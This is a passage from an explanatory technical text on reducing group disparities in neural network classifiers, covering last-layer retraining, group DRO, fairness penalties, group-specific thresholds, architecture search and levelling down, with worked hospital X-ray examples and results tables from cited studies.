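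Balanced retraining is therefore promising when a network has learned the core features but also kept a shortcut, and less promising for a group with only a handful of patients. But the bird experiment is indirect evidence about people, since Dullerud and colleagues did not run the balanced retraining test on demographic groups.

Some of the improvement on CelebA may come from using group labels rather than from the new last layer. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, ordinary training tuned with group labels had already reached 79.7 per cent.

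### Retraining larger pretrained models

Later work found that the retraining data does not always have to be balanced. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that retraining could work well even when group labels were used only to choose among models. LaBonte and colleagues report in a related workshop paper that balancing the class labels alone sometimes brought a significant improvement.

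*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no support for one possible explanation of why even an unbalanced held-out set can help. The explanation was based on neural collapse, in which the representations of all the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point late in training. Held-out examples would be more spread out, so they might give the last layer more to learn from. The experiments also showed that the choice of balancing method can matter a great deal. With Swin-Tiny, a more recent type of image network, worst-cell accuracy depended strongly on whether the researchers discarded, repeated or weighted examples, while average accuracy hardly changed.

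Another option is to mix the representations before retraining. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, pair people who have the same label but belong to different groups, and train the final layers on the average of each pair:

z = (z₁ + z₂)/2

The target is the average of the original network's two predictions. If one entry of Z is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, it is 0.5 in every pair, so it no longer helps predict the label. But the entry is still 0 or 1 for real patients, and training on a constant value need not reduce the weight the network already gives it. Du and colleagues therefore add a penalty if the prediction changes when the mixture is weighted towards one of the two people. The method reduced discrimination on several datasets with little loss of accuracy, although the representation still contained the group information.

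*FairSplit* (2026) tested a related idea on frozen foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The method learns which dimensions of a representation to keep for fair classification. The researchers learned this selection on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by predicting high cheekbones with sex as the protected attribute. They then fitted a new last layer to predict whether a person looks young. Every fairness measure improved on two versions of CLIP and on DINOv2, and the classifiers kept at least 95 per cent of the average precision of ordinary training. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The results suggest that a correction can carry over to a second task, but both tasks used CelebA.

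### Weights that follow the loss

The weights in cell balancing depend on how many examples each cell has, and they stay fixed even if one cell turns out to be much harder than another. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical version for deep networks. Its goal is to find the network settings θ that minimise the loss of the worst-served group:

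minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ))

Training alternates between two steps. It first increases the weight q of each group according to the group's current loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

q₁ ← q₁e^(ηL₁) / (q₁e^(ηL₁) + q₂e^(ηL₂))

with the same formula for q₂. It then adjusts the network to reduce q₁L₁ + q₂L₂.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, η is 1, and the loss is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. Multiplying the weights by e^0.3 and e^0.6 gives 0.675 and 0.911, which become 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling. An adjustment that lowers group 1's loss by 0.03 and raises group 2's by 0.025 reduces the total weighted loss by 0.0025 under equal weights, so training moves towards it. Under the new weights, the same adjustment raises the total by about 0.0016, so training moves away from it. If the two losses stayed the same for ten steps, group 2's weight would reach 95 per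 cent.

The groups in the experiments were again cells. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with sampling every cell equally often, using the best settings for each method. The figures are worst-cell accuracies in per cent.

| | Ordinary training | Equal cells | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

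These results depend on preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both classified nearly every training face correctly, but only 41.1 per cent of new faces in the worst cell. Once every training loss is close to zero, group DRO has no high-loss cell left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights a thousandfold, worst-cell accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent with group DRO but fell to 37.8 per cent with ordinary training, where the network used its limited flexibility to fit the larger cells.

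In small cells, the loss on new data also tends to be higher than the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding C/√n to each cell's loss, where n is the number of examples in the cell and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the hospital example with C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 60 ill patients in group 2 and 0.04 for the 720 well patients in group 1. On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-cell accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

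A group can have a high loss for reasons that training can't fix. In the hospital where half of the illness doesn't show on X-rays, group 2 has the higher loss even with the best possible network. Group DRO would keep moving weight towards group 2, and could make predictions worse for group 1 without improving them for group 2. Wrong labels in group 2 would have a similar effect.

### Fairness on training data and on new data

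Another approach adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested several such penalties, including one on the difference between the groups' losses:

L + α | L₁ − L₂ |

A larger α puts more emphasis on equality. As with group DRO, a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in either group, so the penalty is close to zero even if the network treats the groups unequally on new data.

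The networks were trained on CheXpert's chest X-rays to detect five conditions. The table shows the difference in AUROC between women and men, averaged over those conditions.

| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Departure from equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Departure from demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

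Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can leave a network less fair than ordinary training. The test figures are weak evidence for this because the test set has only 234 images. On about 45,000 validation images, the gaps were small with every method, and the penalties hardly changed them. A safer conclusion is that developers can learn very little from a small gap on the training images.

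The penalty on unequal losses narrowed the gap between the sexes on the test images but widened the gaps between age groups. In face recognition, a similar penalty made training accuracy more equal, with serious drawbacks, but barely changed the accuracy gap on people outside the training data. Although women made up 56 per cent of the people in that training data, the networks were still less accurate for them.

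In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define fairness overfitting as the expected unfairness on new data minus the unfairness on the training data. On COMPAS, they found it with ordinary training and with three fairness penalties, especially with little data. Some penalties reduced it slightly, and others made it up to twice as large.

They also prove an upper limit on it. For demographic parity and groups of fixed size, one version is

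overfitting ≤ √(n/2) × (1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2)) × √I

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n is their sum, and I measures how much the trained model reveals about its training examples. The expression in the middle is the most that replacing one person's data, within fixed group sizes, can change the measured gap. In the hospital with 800 and 200 patients, the limit is 0.14√I. With 500 patients in each group, it would be 0.09√I. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the smallest cell, here the 60 ill patients in group 2, so fairness is harder to estimate from the same number of patients.

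Laakom and colleagues balanced the groups, as the formula suggests, by drawing half of each training batch (the examples used for one update) from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and sex as the protected attribute, this reduced the parity gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third penalty, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126.

Reduced overfitting probably doesn't fully explain why balanced batches helped. Overfitting should be worst in small datasets, but for the first two penalties, balanced batches helped most with the largest dataset. With 250 records, they reduced the gap under the first penalty only from 0.056 to 0.042. Perhaps the penalty works better with balanced batches because each batch contains enough people from the smaller group to estimate the gap.

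### Models and thresholds that depend on the group

All these methods produce one model that applies the same rule to everyone. A developer who knows each person's group could instead train separate models, but small groups may not have enough data. *Fair-Net* (Datta and Swamidass, 2021) found this problem in records of defendants, credit-card customers and census respondents. Its alternative shares the early layers between groups and gives each group its own output branch, which adds only six trainable parameters. This worked better than separate models for the smaller groups, including Black women in the census data, and also made the predicted risks more accurate. The networks had only five units in their hidden layer, so the result may not apply to image networks.

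In the coupled networks of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, each group has its own weights, W₁ or W₂, and training minimises

loss of W₁ on group 1 + loss of W₂ on group 2 + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + (γ/2)‖W₁ − W₂‖²

The term with λ keeps the weights small, and the term with γ pulls the two models together. If γ is zero, the models are separate, and if it is very large, they are identical.

Suppose each model has a single weight, whose best value is 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, and each patient's loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the best value for that patient's group. With 800 patients in group 1, 200 in group 2 and no penalty on size, a shared model's weight would be 1.2, close to the larger group's best value. With γ = 160, the coupled weights are 1.1 and 1.6. The smaller group's weight moves four times as far from its best value as the larger group's does, because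 the smaller group has a quarter as many patients.

In the teacher-mixture model, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared coupling with reweighting by label and group. With reweighting, different fairness measures were best at different weights, and the one setting that came close to satisfying several of them greatly reduced accuracy for both groups. With coupling, nearly the same value of γ was best for all the measures. It also minimised the accuracy gap, without making predictions worse for the larger group. The model satisfied the measures only approximately, so this result is consistent with the rule that some fairness measures are incompatible. The researchers saw similar behaviour on CelebA but call those results preliminary.

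The simplest group-specific method leaves the model unchanged and applies a different threshold to each group. This can completely correct a constant shift in scores. In the earlier example, the detector adds 0.5 to every score in one group, and raising that group's threshold from 1 to 1.5 makes both of its error rates equal to the other group's.

Choosing thresholds can't add information that the scores lack. If the average scores of well and ill patients are 2 standard deviations apart in group 1 but only 1.5 apart in group 2, thresholds that detect 80 per cent of ill patients in each group flag 12 per cent of well patients in group 1 and 26 per cent in group 2. Satisfying equalized odds at group 2's rates would mean detecting only 80 per cent of ill patients in group 1, although a threshold that flags 26 per cent of that group's well patients would detect 91 per cent.

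| Method | Who needs a group label before deployment | Group needed for each prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | People in the retraining set, or only those used to choose a model | No |
| Group DRO or a fairness penalty | Everyone in the training set | No |
| Separate, branched or coupled models | Everyone in the training set | Yes |
| Group-specific thresholds | People used to set the thresholds | Yes |

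Methods that use a person's group for each prediction can treat two people with the same measurements differently because of their sex or race. With group-specific thresholds, even two people with the same risk score can receive different decisions, which US law forbids in employment tests. Medicine is more permissive about sex, and doctors routinely use a lower haemoglobin cut-off to diagnose anaemia in women than in men. Using race is more contentious, and in 2021 American kidney specialists recommended dropping it from the standard formula for kidney function, partly because the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier and could delay their treatment.

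Group-specific thresholds are also difficult to use in practice. A hospital has to ask patients for information they may not want to give, and it needs a rule for people whose group is unknown or who belong to several groups. It could infer the group from the X-ray instead, but some patients would then get the wrong threshold. Methods that don't take the group as an input at prediction time don't fully avoid the legal problem either, because a network can learn to infer the group from the image, as Lohaus and colleagues found with parity penalties.

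### Searching for a fairer architecture

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce disparities in face recognition by changing the network's design. They did 355 training runs, covering 29 architectures with different loss functions and training settings, on the face datasets CelebA and VGGFace2. Both training sets were balanced by sex.

A photograph's rank is the number of images of other people that the network placed closer to it than an image of the same person, so a rank of zero means a correct match. The study measured unfairness as the difference between the average ranks of women and men. Among reasonably accurate networks, this difference was only weakly correlated with the error rate (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network did not reliably give the fairest one.

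Dooley and colleagues then ran an automated search for networks with both low error and low disparity. The search covered 729 variants of the architecture that had done best, and also varied the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. On new CelebA photographs, the three networks it found had error rates of 3 to 4 per cent. No standard architecture with an error rate below 10 per cent matched them on both accuracy and fairness. One standard network remained competitive on fairness, but its error rate was 13 per cent.

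Dooley and colleagues show that architecture matters when the photographs stay the same, and they describe biases as "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". But Albiero and colleagues found that equal numbers of women and men do not make the photographs equally easy to match. The architecture may determine how much this difference in difficulty leads to errors. The measure of disparity, the difference between the groups' average ranks, also depends on overall accuracy. If the average rank fell from 4 to 2 for women and from 2 to 1 for men, the disparity would halve, although the women's average would still be twice the men's.

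### Comparisons with ordinary training

A new method can look effective because its developers tuned it more carefully than the ordinary network they compared it with. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets under the same conditions. The methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over ordinary training, whether or not the test data resembled the training data. This does not prove that the methods never work. Yang and colleagues narrowed some gaps at the original hospital, although the corrections often failed to carry over to new hospitals.

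Zong and colleagues found that the rule for choosing the final model could have a significant effect on fairness. Suppose two training runs on the hospital's data produce one network with accuracies of 90 per cent in group 1 and 80 in group 2, and another with 87 and 83. A developer who goes by average accuracy will choose the first network, which averages 88 per cent against the second's 86.2, but one who goes by accuracy in the worse-served group will choose the second and reduce the gap between groups from 10 points to 4 without any special training method.

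### Levelling down

A gap can also close because predictions get worse for the better-served group, which is known as levelling down. Suppose the hospital's detector finds 72 of the 80 ill patients in group 1 (90 per cent) and 48 of the 60 in group 2 (80 per cent). If a fairness method brings both rates to 75 per cent, the gap disappears, but the detector misses 15 more ill patients, including three in group 2, which the method was meant to help.

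Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this pattern in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods narrowed gaps by making the classifiers worse for every group, and most of all for the best-served ones. The researchers argue that most methods designed for small models are unsuitable for large ones. A small model often has to compromise between groups, so a penalty can shift the compromise towards the worse-served group. A large network may already fit all the training examples, which leaves no such compromise to shift. Their own method, which adapts how the training images are altered, was the only one they tested that improved performance for disadvantaged groups.

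Readers can't tell whether levelling down has occurred from a report that gives only the gap between groups. The next table illustrates this with Cherepanova and colleagues' AUROCs for detecting consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, on the 234 test X-rays. With so few images, the differences may be due to chance.

| Training method | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.088 |
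| Penalty on unequal losses | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.016 |
| Parity penalty, calculated on held-out images | 0.712 | 0.640 | 0.072 |

Both penalties narrowed the gap. The change can be split into two parts:

reduction in gap = fall for the better-served group + rise for the worse-served group

The penalty on unequal losses narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.072. Men's results fell by 0.061 and women's rose by 0.011, so about 85 per cent of the improvement came from worse results for men. With the parity penalty, men's results fell by 0.184 and women's by 0.168, so the gap narrowed by 0.016 only because men lost slightly more than women.

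Researchers can show this by reporting each group's results before and after the change, the number of people in each group, and the variation between training runs. For a detector used with a threshold, they also need to report the true-positive and false-positive rates, since lowering the threshold finds more illness in a group but causes more false alarms. The comparison is fair only if they chose the ordinary network by the same rule as the new one.
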